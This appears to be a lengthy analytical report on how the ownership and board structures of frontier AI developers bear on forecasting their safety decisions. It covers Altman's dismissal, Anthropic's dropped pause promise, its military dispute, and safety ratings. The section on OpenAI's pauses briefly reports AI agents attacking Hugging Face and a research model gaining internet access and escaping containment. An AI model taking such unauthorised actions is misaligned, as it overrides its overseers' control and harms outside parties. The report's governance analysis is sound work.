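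A state stake can still signal a government's interest in a developer, because governments tend to invest in companies they consider important. They are also likely to watch those companies closely and pressure them in other ways. A forecaster who learns that state investors have bought a stake in a developer should expect more official attention, but should not assume that it will favour caution. A government worried about cyberattacks might want a model held back, while one worried about losing to a foreign rival might want it released sooner.

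A recent change in DeepSeek's funding may help tell the two explanations apart. Between June and October 2026, the state's share of the money DeepSeek had raised rose from about 2% to 19%, while no comparable change is publicly known at Zhipu or MiniMax. If state shareholders affect safety decisions, DeepSeek's testing, release dates and openness should start to diverge from those of the other two companies over the next year or two. If all three change together, the more likely cause is a new rule or a shift in official policy that applies to everyone.

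## Is a developer with one clear controller easier to predict?

Meta, SpaceX's xAI division and Google DeepMind have no trust or foundation above them, and anyone can look up who holds most of the votes. There is little sign that outsiders forecast safety decisions better at these three than at OpenAI or Anthropic, so unclear control may not be what makes those decisions hard to forecast. When control is simple, outsiders can tell who would win a dispute, but the outcome still depends on what that person wants, and a large parent company may publish very little about its AI division's decisions.

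### Who has the votes

| Parent company | Controller | Votes | Equity | Control wedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | 13.5% | 47 points |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | 82.4% | About 42% | About 40 points |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | 52.7% | About 11% | About 42 points |

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, shows that Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes with about 13% of the equity (341.8 million of 2.54 billion shares), so a forecaster can more or less ignore what Meta's other shareholders want. A pension fund that asked Meta to give every share one vote said 88% of outside shareholders had backed the idea in 2025, but on current holdings that would be only about 34% of the total vote.

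Musk is even harder to remove. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), his Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect most of the board. Only Class B holders can dismiss him as chief executive or chairman, and Open MIC's *Investor Brief* points out that this leaves Musk as the only person who could fire him.

The 42% figure for Musk's equity comes from an investors' letter that Fortune (2026) described. SpaceX's own numbers allow a rough check. Class B shares supply 81.1 of his 82.4 percentage points of voting power, so he owns about 9.4 shares for every 100 votes in the company. SpaceX has at most 27 shares for every 100 votes, so he owns at least 35% of its shares.

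In theory, Musk's financial interest is a better guide to his decisions than Zuckerberg's is to his. By Bebchuk and colleagues' formula, Zuckerberg could gain from a choice that destroyed up to $6.40 of total value for each dollar of private benefit, while the limit for Musk is about $1.40.

Alphabet doesn't really have one controller. Its *2026 Proxy Statement* reports that Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin has 25.3%, so if they disagreed, other shareholders would decide. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has less than 1%. These percentages show who could dismiss Pichai, but they are little help in working out who would decide to delay a Gemini model.

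### xAI's changes of form

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, with a duty to weigh the public benefit against profit. xAI had given up that status by May 2024, but few outsiders knew until CNBC reported it from state records in August 2025. In March 2025 xAI bought X, Musk's social network. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, and listed on the stock market in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

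A company with one clear controller can still be opaque. Musk controlled xAI throughout, and SpaceX restated its past accounts to include xAI and X because all three had been under common control. Someone who tracked only the controller would have known who was in charge but missed that xAI had dropped a legal duty. The duty was weak, since the public could not sue to enforce it, but xAI dropped it more than a year before most people found out.

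Joining SpaceX made xAI less opaque in one respect, because SpaceX had to describe its risks to investors. It told them that xAI's Grok models had a "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode, and that such modes increased the risk of explicit content, nonconsensual imagery and regulatory action. Authorities in several countries were already investigating allegations that people had used its AI products to make nonconsensual explicit images and sexualised content involving children. SpaceX also named California's and New York's frontier AI laws among the rules that could restrict its products.

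This is useful to a forecaster, because a company that knows a feature is risky and offers it anyway will probably make similar choices again. But SpaceX discusses how these modes might harm the company without explaining who approved them or what tests they had to pass. Its discussion would be much less help in predicting whether xAI would hold back a model that could design a dangerous virus.

Before SpaceX published its prospectus, former OpenAI employees and several AI safety nonprofits wrote that investors needed "more information to reasonably price" its AI business, as quoted in JBizNews' *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks*. One signatory was Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit co-founded by former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, according to a press report on Encode's website.

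After the listing, SOC Investment Group complained to the US securities regulator that SpaceX had not disclosed that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March 2026, or that Musk had posted that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC, which advises union-linked pension funds, owned no SpaceX shares and had already warned investors about them. Its complaint concerned the value of xAI's assets. The departures also matter for safety forecasts, because xAI's past decisions are evidence about both Musk and the people around him, and many of those people had left.

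### DeepMind's attempt at independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014 and promised it an ethics and safety board. Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor, told The Guardian that, as far as he knew, Google's offer was not the highest, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of this promise.

The public learned about Google's ethics board only through a leak. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, could only speculate about whether Google wanted an army of robots or a better search engine. In 2016 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company had convened the board but that its discussions were confidential. A year later DeepMind still refused to name the members. It did name the members of a separate board for its health projects and let them speak publicly, so it evidently could have been more open.

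In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that a contract from when Google bought DeepMind would put the ethics board in control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Meanwhile, DeepMind's managers were negotiating for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. Google called off the talks in April 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported the following month. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, explains that the proposals made no financial sense for Google, which had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still funding it. A board of mostly Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

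An outsider who had looked only at ownership would have predicted this correctly, because Google owned DeepMind and could refuse to let it go. People who trusted a safeguard they couldn't examine were the most likely to be wrong.

Knowing who owned DeepMind was less useful for predicting how Google would use its control. In 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a critical forum post. The post argues that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like this would happen. The ownership chart had shown since 2014 that Google could override DeepMind's wishes, but not that it would do so on this issue or in 2026.

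### One person can change course

Zuckerberg and Musk have both taken positions that would have misled a forecaster. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that openly released AI models would be safer than the alternatives. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Musk signed a public letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, the same month he registered xAI.

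A group's decision can be easier to predict than an individual's. Suppose each director has an 80% chance of favouring the release of a model. If one director decides alone, a forecast of release will be right 80% of the time. If seven directors decide by majority and vote independently, the same forecast will be right about 97% of the time, because at least four of them would have to vote against release to block it. In practice the advantage is smaller, since directors talk to each other and often rely on the same chief executive for information.

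Some evidence from ordinary companies fits the idea that boards moderate one person's judgement. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, found that share returns varied more at large American companies where the chief executive had more power over decisions. That doesn't show that safety decisions vary more too.

One committee of Meta's board oversees product compliance, including for AI, and another oversees strategic risks. But Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the directors on both, so the committees can restrain him only as long as he accepts their procedures.

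### What a parent company need not report

A listed company doesn't have to disclose what is immaterial to its investors, and at a company as large as Meta that could include a major safety decision. Accountants often start with 5% of profit as a rough threshold for materiality, although regulators warn against relying on it alone. Meta's operating income was $83.3 billion in 2025, so the threshold would be about $4.2 billion, and shelving a model at a cost of $4 billion would fall below it.

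Even the cost of developing AI is hard to see. Meta divides its costs between its apps and Reality Labs, which makes headsets, and gives no separate figure for AI models. Alphabet includes the development of its general AI models in company-wide costs. Anthropic sells little besides AI, so it would find it much harder to argue that shelving its best model was unimportant to investors.

If a parent company says nothing about its delays, outsiders may wrongly conclude that it never delays anything.

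### What an assessor gains

A developer with one clear controller is easier to predict in some ways. Someone forecasting a release at OpenAI has to allow for a small chance that the board will dismiss the chief executive, as it did in 2023. At Meta or SpaceX, that chance is close to zero unless the controller wants to leave. An assessor can also concentrate on one person's record instead of working out how founders, trustees, employees and investors would behave in a dispute.

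When a developer has one clear controller, outsiders also know whom to hold responsible. Outside shareholders couldn't outvote Zuckerberg at Meta, but they could sue him, and in November 2025 he and other current and former directors agreed to a $190 million settlement of shareholders' claims over privacy failures. The prospect of a lawsuit may make a controller more careful, though a suit can come years after a decision and may not reveal how the controller made it.

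A long record is less useful for prediction if it comes from different circumstances. Much of Musk's record comes from rockets, where he needs a licence. After several Starship test flights went wrong, the US Federal Aviation Administration allowed further flights only if it found that the problem did not affect public safety. A new Grok model needs no such licence from any US agency. If Musk waited for approval before launching a rocket, he might still behave quite differently when no regulator can stop him.

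I think having one clear controller makes a developer easier to predict only in disputes over who is in charge. To predict routine safety decisions, an assessor needs to know how consistently the controller has acted in similar cases, and for frontier AI there are only a few years of cases.

### Safety reports at launch

Every developer faces a choice about whether to publish a safety report when it releases a new model. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, so comparing 2026 releases would mostly show who obeyed the law. The table instead compares one major release per developer from 2025, when developers had more choice.

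| Developer | Final control in 2025 | Model and release date | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Llama 4, 5 April | Same day, as a short part of the model's documentation |
| xAI | Musk | Grok 4, 9 July | About six weeks later |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | About three weeks later |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit | GPT-5, 7 August | Same day |
| Anthropic | Trust that elects most directors | Claude Opus 4, 22 May | Same day |

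OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers under nonprofit or trust control, both published on the day of release. Of the other three, only Meta did. But if control made no difference, there would still be a 30% chance that the three developers that published on time included both OpenAI and Anthropic. If Meta had been late too, the chance that OpenAI and Anthropic were the two on time would have been 10%, and a comparison of only five companies can't provide much stronger evidence than that.

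The pattern also depends on which models are compared. It would disappear if GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-5 in the table, because OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic also differ from the other three developers in ways unrelated to their legal structure. For example, both started with safety as part of their stated purpose.

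A developer is predictable if it repeats its behaviour, even if it always publishes six weeks late. Neither Google nor xAI did so. British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over its late report, according to an August 2025 headline on Fortune's *Google DeepMind* page. That November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and xAI released Grok 4.1, each with a safety document on the same day. Control of the two companies had not changed, so public criticism and California's new law, which the governor had signed in September, are more likely explanations.

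## Have published control structures predicted what developers did?

Published control structures have been a fairly good guide to who could make a decision at OpenAI and Anthropic, but a poor guide to what they would decide. Five episodes between November 2023 and September 2026 fit this pattern. It is harder to tell how well outsiders predicted these episodes, because forecasts dated before the event are missing for most of them.

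### Altman's dismissal and return

In 2023 the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had full control of the business. According to Fried and Reiter, their only duty seems to have been to pursue the charity's mission. OpenAI warned investors that they could lose their entire investment. It also published a diagram of this arrangement, so anyone could have worked out that four directors were enough to dismiss Sam Altman, and that Microsoft could not outvote them even though it owned 49% of the business.

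Without dated forecasts, nobody can measure how badly outsiders misjudged the risk. Microsoft's shares fell on news of the dismissal, so investors had not fully expected it, but the fall doesn't show whether they had put the chance at 1% or 20%.

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. An OpenAI executive told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On 20 November about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, and Mira Murati, the board's first choice to replace Altman. Two days later the board gave in and agreed to reinstate Altman, and only one of the four directors, Adam D'Angelo, kept his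 seat.

The directors used their formal power to dismiss Altman, but employees and Microsoft brought him back. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains why the employees had so much at stake. A sale of their shares that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. While Altman was out, investors were withdrawing from such sales and considering valuing the shares at zero. Skilled engineers could also find other jobs easily, which made their threat to leave credible.

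Altman's dismissal was surprising because the directors had discretion. The rules clearly allowed them to dismiss him, but an outsider could not tell from the rules whether they would. His return was hard to predict more because of complexity. Altman had said in June 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers, and people knew that employees held valuable shares. The diagram showed neither fact, so an outsider had to connect them.

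### The drift towards profit

One explanation is that commercial pressure gradually weakens a company's social mission, regardless of its charter. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this "amoral drift" and developed the idea for listed companies with many small shareholders.

Suppose a buyer offers $110 for shares worth $100 and plans to raise profits by polluting. One shareholder would give up $50 to avoid being responsible for the pollution, and would refuse the offer if their decision alone determined whether the takeover succeeded. But if the chance of that is one in a thousand, the expected moral cost of selling is 5 cents, so the shareholder takes the extra $10. Others reason the same way, and the takeover succeeds. Directors who foresee this may have the company pollute before a buyer appears, to keep their jobs.

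The law scholar Roberto Tallarita was the first to apply the idea to AI companies. In December 2023 he wrote that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", in a passage Fried and Reiter quote.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* traces the pressure to employees and suppliers, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not have many small shareholders at the time. Hart and Zingales's remedies, such as unequal voting rights or a board like a charity's, take power away from shareholders. The two developers used similar remedies, which do not stop employees from leaving.

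According to the same chapter, the law also gives Anthropic's trustees a reason to favor profit over safety, because stockholders might sue them for harming the company but would be unlikely to sue them for allowing a profitable but unsafe strategy.

In 2025 the chapter predicted that both companies would probably drift towards profit. The forecast was made before four of the five episodes, but it gave no date, probability or measure of drift. A company that resists pressure this year may still give in next year, so almost no single event could prove the forecast wrong.

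### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter worry that mission guardians may do too much because of the incentives they face. Nobody can dismiss fully insulated guardians, and no pay scheme can reward them for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that benefit well enough. The guardians may therefore act in ways that hurt investors and defeat their own mission. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", and their main example is Ben & Jerry's.

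To buy Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the consumer goods group Unilever agreed to give the company an 11-member board. Nine seats were for independent directors, who chose their own colleagues and successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, while the independent directors were responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand.

The two sides settled their disputes in private for about two decades. The board says that in 2008 its objections stopped the closure of a factory in Vermont.

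In May 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, decided that selling ice cream in the West Bank was inconsistent with the integrity of the brand. In July the company announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory and would not renew the contract of its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, after 2022. Israeli law does not let a company refuse to sell in some places while selling elsewhere in the country, so leaving the territories in practice meant leaving Israel. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, still added a promise to stay in Israel, which the board publicly disowned.

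At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Zinger, a licensee whose contract was expiring, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by permanently giving him the business in Israel and the territories, under Hebrew and Arabic brand names. The board's attempt to end his sales led instead to his owning the business.

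The directors sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands the next year. The new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, limited directors to nine years of service, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the company's code of conduct. In early 2026 Mittal and the others asked a court for permission to challenge both changes.

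The case is good evidence that guardians can defeat their own purpose, but weaker evidence about what they cost investors. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, when it also published disappointing results. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.

The founding documents would not have helped anyone predict the board's decision. They described the social mission as "nonpartisan" and listed 11 priorities, including sustainability and opposition to a growth hormone used in dairy cows. In 2000 Ben & Jerry's had even agreed to help Unilever obtain the right to do business in Israel. The decision was hard to foresee because the directors had discretion over the "social mission", which could cover almost anything they came to care about. The documents would have been much more useful for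 predicting who would win the dispute, since Unilever controlled operations and could hand the business to Zinger.

Fried and Reiter see the same harm to both investors and safety at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and Sutskever, Murati and other safety-minded researchers eventually left. That case is less convincing. The board did endanger investors, but three months later the company was worth far more than it had been the year before. No one can know how safe OpenAI would have been if the directors had not acted against Altman.

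The theory does not predict trouble at every company with an unusual controller. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes at the Hershey chocolate company, but it needs Hershey's profits to run a school, so its interests largely match those of other shareholders. A similar foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker. Forecasters therefore need to know whether a controller's mission requires giving up profit, as OpenAI's sometimes does.

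### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's structure in early 2026 gave outsiders some reason to expect caution. The company had a legal duty to weigh a public benefit, and its trust was gaining the right to choose most directors. But the promise to pause was in a policy Anthropic had written for itself. The first version, from September 2023, said its safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause if the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay on who could stop Anthropic, points out that the same document let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers did not match them.

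Traders on a prediction market put the chance that the policy would ever lead Anthropic to pause at about a third when the policy was new and about 2% by June 2026, with a drop at each revision. Because the market was about a pause, it can't be used to score forecasts of whether Anthropic would abandon the promise. The falling odds do show that traders were losing faith in the promise, which they could do by reading each new version, without knowing who held which shares.

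On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a set of goals that it called nonbinding. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI, a research organisation, largely agreed and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard.

Competition, or the leaders' beliefs about it, seems to have decided the outcome. The drift theory fits well. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* adds that each weakening of the policy came at a higher valuation, but this is poor evidence because Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion to $380 billion in under three years. Policy changes of any kind, including stricter ones, would also have come at higher and higher valuations.

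Anthropic's use of its discretion surprised people because they remembered the promise but had forgotten the escape clause, which had always been public. Not every later change loosened the policy, since version 3.2 let the trust require outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

### The dispute over military use

Later that week, Anthropic's talks with the Department of War over military use of its Claude models broke down publicly. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never publicly applied to an American firm. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI signed a contract with the department and did not visibly resist.

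Someone comparing the two structures would probably have expected the opposite, because only OpenAI's directors must put the mission first on safety issues. But OpenAI has not said whether a military contract counts as a safety issue, so the rule may never have applied. Both companies' decisions were surprising mainly because they had discretion, and at OpenAI partly because it has not made clear what its rule covers.

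The available market prices date from after Anthropic's refusal, so they cannot show whether anyone foresaw it. *Mantic Monday*, a round-up of prediction markets published a few days later, reported a 28% chance that the designation would stick. In late March, federal judge Rita Lin blocked both it and the presidential order, and found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. But a second, parallel designation survived an appeal and was still in force in June. The forecast's Brier score is therefore 0.08 (good) if only the first designation counts, and 0.52 (bad) if the second counts too.

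Traders predicted the financial outcome more accurately. Their estimate of Anthropic's value at its listing fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion after the designation, then recovered within a day or two. By late May, investors valued the company at $965 billion.

*Mantic Monday* explained the recovery partly by ownership. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had too much invested in Anthropic to let Hegseth cut it off from their computers, and that they had good lobbyists. It put each company's stake at about 10%, although Microsoft's was closer to 1%. The error did no harm because the argument needed only a rough idea of who had money at risk.

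*The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, a paper by UCLA scholar Goldblatt, gives the best-known explanation of why the two developers behaved differently. It concludes that "leadership conviction, not corporate form" separated them. Anthropic had the thinner structure but a leader willing to risk the company.

Goldblatt also argues that the public benefit corporation has the opposite of its intended effect at OpenAI. Lawmakers designed it for businesses that start out seeking profit and add a mission, so it protects directors who give up profit. Because OpenAI started with the mission, the same protection now covers directors who give up some of the mission for profit. The law also shields them from paying damages for such choices, and the goal of benefiting humanity is too broad for a court to judge them by. Goldblatt doubts that stricter rules would help much against government compulsion,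 steady commercial pressure, or an executive who acts without the board.

Anthropic's leaders took a real risk when they refused, because nobody could have counted on the outcome being so mild. Hegseth first said that no military contractor could do any business with the company, which could have cut it off from the computers it rents from Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic maintained that the label affected only work on military contracts. On that reading, *Mantic Monday* put the likely loss at around a tenth of Anthropic's business. The refusal also brought publicity that lifted Claude's app from 120th place in January to first.

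OpenAI's side of the comparison is less certain. *Mantic Monday* describes OpenAI's contract as "substantially similar" to the one Anthropic wanted. If so, OpenAI may have obtained much the same limits without a public fight, and the leaders' convictions would explain the fight better than the contract terms would.

### The limited release of Mythos

Anthropic's directors could lawfully have released Claude Mythos to everyone or withheld it, and the trustees had no vote on the decision. In April 2026 the company gave access only to selected organisations, a step the trustees reportedly encouraged. That same month, directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board for the first time, when Vas Narasimhan joined.

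This decision is only weak evidence for a forecast that the trust would make Anthropic more cautious. Trustees don't exercise their legal powers by giving advice, and no public evidence shows that managers wanted a wider release. Without dated forecasts of the decision, outsiders' accuracy can't be measured here either. The decision was surprising because it was discretionary, and opacity makes it hard to tell how much the trustees influenced it.

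Holding Mythos back may also have cost less than it seemed to. By June about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries had access, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the restriction had become a selling point, whereas customers never see a decision not to train a model and so cannot reward it. If that is right, forecasters should expect developers to restrict finished models more readily than they pause training. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model in its most capable class that anyone could use.

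The US order against foreign users came three days later, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide because it could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough. According to the essay, the order came after Amazon's chief executive took a report of a flaw to the White House, and at least five other companies raised the matter with officials. A forecaster who looked at Amazon's stake in Anthropic would have expected Amazon to protect Anthropic's sales.

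### OpenAI's two pauses

At OpenAI, both the managers and the Foundation's safety committee could stop work on a dangerous model. In a May 2026 forecast, Fried and Reiter doubted that the Foundation's directors would endanger investors in the short run the way their predecessors had in 2023.

These scholars take guardians' formal powers more seriously than any others do, but their forecast had little to do with the formal structure, which they thought was nearly as risky as before. They reasoned that OpenAI had new directors, presumably chosen to behave differently. Its rivals had caught up, so holding OpenAI back would do less good, and OpenAI's engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. The Foundation would also lose money if the company did badly.

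Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* sets the terms of a betting market that pays if OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or DeepMind pauses training or development of any model for safety reasons. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027* recorded a price of 10% on 3 June 2026, with 212 days left.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives these dates.

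OpenAI's August pause appears to meet Kalshi's terms, which would give the June price of 10% a Brier score of 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for a guess of 50%. But one result can't show that the traders were careless, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. People had also traded only $4 in the previous day, so the price may have reflected the views of one or two traders.

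Another price shows how rough these numbers are. An undated copy of Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, probably from late 2024, lists a related question at 16%, on whether OpenAI would voluntarily pause its work on new capabilities before 2027. Kalshi's question covered four companies and almost any kind of pause, so its price should have been higher than Manifold's, but it was lower. The different dates may explain part of the gap.

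The failures seem to have prompted both pauses. The first came within weeks of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and the second followed another escape from containment. No one could have predicted these failures from full knowledge of OpenAI's ownership. Once the failures happened, the pauses were still a surprise because they were discretionary, and nothing in the published control structure required them.

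OpenAI's pauses also count against the view that no developer will slow down alone. OpenAI did so twice in two months, while Anthropic had dropped its promise partly because competitors would not stop. But the pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety required a year-long pause.

### Which explanation fits best?

| Episode | Drift towards profit | Guardians who do too much | Leaders' conviction |
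|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal | Does not explain it | Good fit | Fits the directors |
| Altman's return | Good fit | Fits, since the board's move backfired | Poor fit, since determined directors lost |
| Dropped promise to pause | Good fit | No guardian is known to have acted | Fits, if leaders had stopped believing in pausing alone |
| Military dispute | May fit OpenAI, but not Anthropic | No guardian is known to have acted | Good fit for Anthropic |
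| Limited release of Mythos | Poor fit, unless the limits helped sales | Trustees reportedly encouraged it, with no clear harm to investors | Fits |
| OpenAI's pauses | Poor fit, but the pauses were short | No sign of it | Unclear |

The conviction column appears to match developers' decisions best, but partly because people infer leaders' conviction from those decisions. If Anthropic had accepted the military's terms, the same people could have said that its leaders lacked conviction. Conviction helps forecasters only if they have evidence of what leaders believe before those leaders decide.

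Anthropic made two decisions in the last week of February under the same owners, trust and leaders. It gave up a promise that its leaders thought pointless unless rivals joined in, and it kept limits on military use at considerable risk. The leaders' specific beliefs, one of which Kaplan had stated openly, can explain the difference. The company's structure cannot, and neither can a general willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A forecaster would have done better to read what the leaders said about pausing and about weapons than to rate how principled they were.

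Structure still mattered because it determined whose beliefs decided the outcome. If OpenAI's charter had given Microsoft the votes, the board could not have dismissed Altman, whatever the directors believed. In four of the five episodes, the managers' beliefs probably decided the outcome.

### Famous surprises and forgotten forecasts

These five episodes are a biased sample because people remember dramatic cases and rarely write about the many launches that boards allowed and outsiders expected. Someone who predicted every year from 2001 to 2020 that Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever would avoid an open fight would have been right 20 times. The same prediction for 2021, the year people discuss, would have been wrong.

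Fried and Reiter stress that both companies with fully insulated guardians have had a meltdown. Adding Anthropic makes it two companies out of three. The three arrangements have lasted about 36 years combined, so there has been roughly one meltdown every 18 years, or a chance of about 6% a year. Two events are too few for a reliable rate, but the annual figure is more useful than the share of companies for forecasting the next 12 months.

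Market traders also made correct forecasts that got little attention. Traders on Manifold put the chance that OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause on all large training runs before 2026 at 12%, and none is known to have announced one. Traders who expected Anthropic's valuation to withstand the military dispute were also right.

Hindsight also makes the surprises look more predictable than they were. After Altman's return, it seemed obvious that employees held the power, but if they had stayed quiet, the nonprofit's legal control would have seemed an equally obvious explanation for the outcome. Assessors can guard against this only by writing down in advance what would count as their prediction being wrong.

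In June 2026, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* claimed that no existing arrangement could reliably stop Anthropic from training its next model, and listed three findings that would disprove the claim. The first was a public charter that kept the trust's majority on the board and expressly reserved the power to halt development. The second was a new policy with limits that outsiders could check. The third was a case in which Anthropic, once listed, delayed something important and told its shareholders why. Anthropic's October filing kept the trust's majority, but the law scholar Kevin Frazier knew of no express power to halt development, so the claim has held up on the first point.

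## How do safety ratings treat ownership, and which disclosures would help?

Safety ratings give ownership very little weight. Two of the most detailed, from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, have no criterion on who appoints a developer's directors or who can overrule them. Share filings supply much of this information, and safety laws require developers to describe how they manage risk. But no source routinely shows the public who made a particular safety decision. A register of decisions could provide that information, though nobody has shown that it would work.

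### What the ratings measure

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, risk governance makes up 25% of the total score, and decision-making makes up 25% of that, or 6.25% of the total. The governance score has 20 criteria in six groups:

- **Decision-making (25%):** an owner for each key risk, a risk committee of managers, a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead, and a plan for incidents.
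- **Advice and challenge (20%):** an executive risk officer, an advisory committee, a system for tracking risks, people who can challenge managers, reports to the board, and a central risk team.
- **Audit (20%):** internal and external auditors.
- **Oversight (20%):** a board committee on risk, and a body outside the board.
- **Culture (10%):** leaders' commitment, staff habits, and freedom to speak up.
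- **Transparency (5%):** public information on risks and governance, and information shared with governments and other companies.

None of SaferAI's 20 criteria covers who appoints the directors or who can override them. The two oversight criteria come closest, and each is worth 2.5% of the total. Anthropic scored 75% on having an oversight body outside the board, because it consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust and sends the Trust reports. SaferAI did not cite the Trust's power to elect most of the directors as a reason for the score. If Anthropic abolished the Trust, its total score would fall only from 34% to about 32%.

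OpenAI scored 90% for its board's safety committee but 0% for oversight from outside the board. SaferAI gave credit only for what the frameworks contain, so it gave none for the OpenAI Foundation's right to choose the company's directors.

SaferAI penalises discretion by scoring a company that "may consider" a pause lower than one that promises to pause. The study warns that vague commitments make a company's decisions hard to predict. This scoring helps a forecaster judge how much freedom a safety policy leaves to managers, but not which managers, directors or owners would use it.

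SaferAI scored Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI between 12% and 16% on governance, compared with 35% for OpenAI and 49% for Anthropic. The scores mostly reflect how fully each company describes its committees, reports and audits, rather than whether it has a single controller. Meta could earn a high score by publishing a better framework, even if Mark Zuckerberg kept his majority of the company's votes.

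### A rating that does consider company structure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers in six areas, one of which is governance and accountability. One of that area's four indicators covers company structure, including the ownership model and directors' legal duties, and the other three cover whistleblowing. Each area counts equally towards the overall grade, but reviewers choose how to weight the indicators within it. If they weighted the four indicators equally, company structure would make up about 4% of the overall grade.

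The index therefore considers ownership more directly than SaferAI does, but it gives reviewers little information about it. For six of the nine developers, the entry on company structure is little more than "For-profit company". Meta's entry omits Zuckerberg's majority of the votes, and the entry for Zhipu, listed as Z.ai, omits its local-government investors. The six developers received governance grades from C- to F. Since their structure entries are nearly identical, the differences in grades presumably come from whistleblowing or from what reviewers already knew.

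Anthropic's entry is longer but out of date. The institute carried it over from the summer 2025 edition, so it describes the Trust's majority on the board as still to come. By 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, the Trust had gained that majority and then lost it when a director resigned.

The reviewers' recommendations are more useful to a forecaster than the grades. They want OpenAI to prevent its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and they point out that nobody outside Google DeepMind knows which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The institute asks developers about their outside evaluators' financial and governance ties, and it could ask the same about the developers' own directors.

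PitchBook gave ownership more weight, basing a fifth of its score for Anthropic on governance. Investors have an obvious reason to care about votes, but people who rate safety practices have to show that votes affect safety. Other ratings measure the models themselves. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a tracker that compares how models behave as autonomous agents. That comparison may help an assessor estimate how much harm a model could do, but not whether its developer would hold it back.

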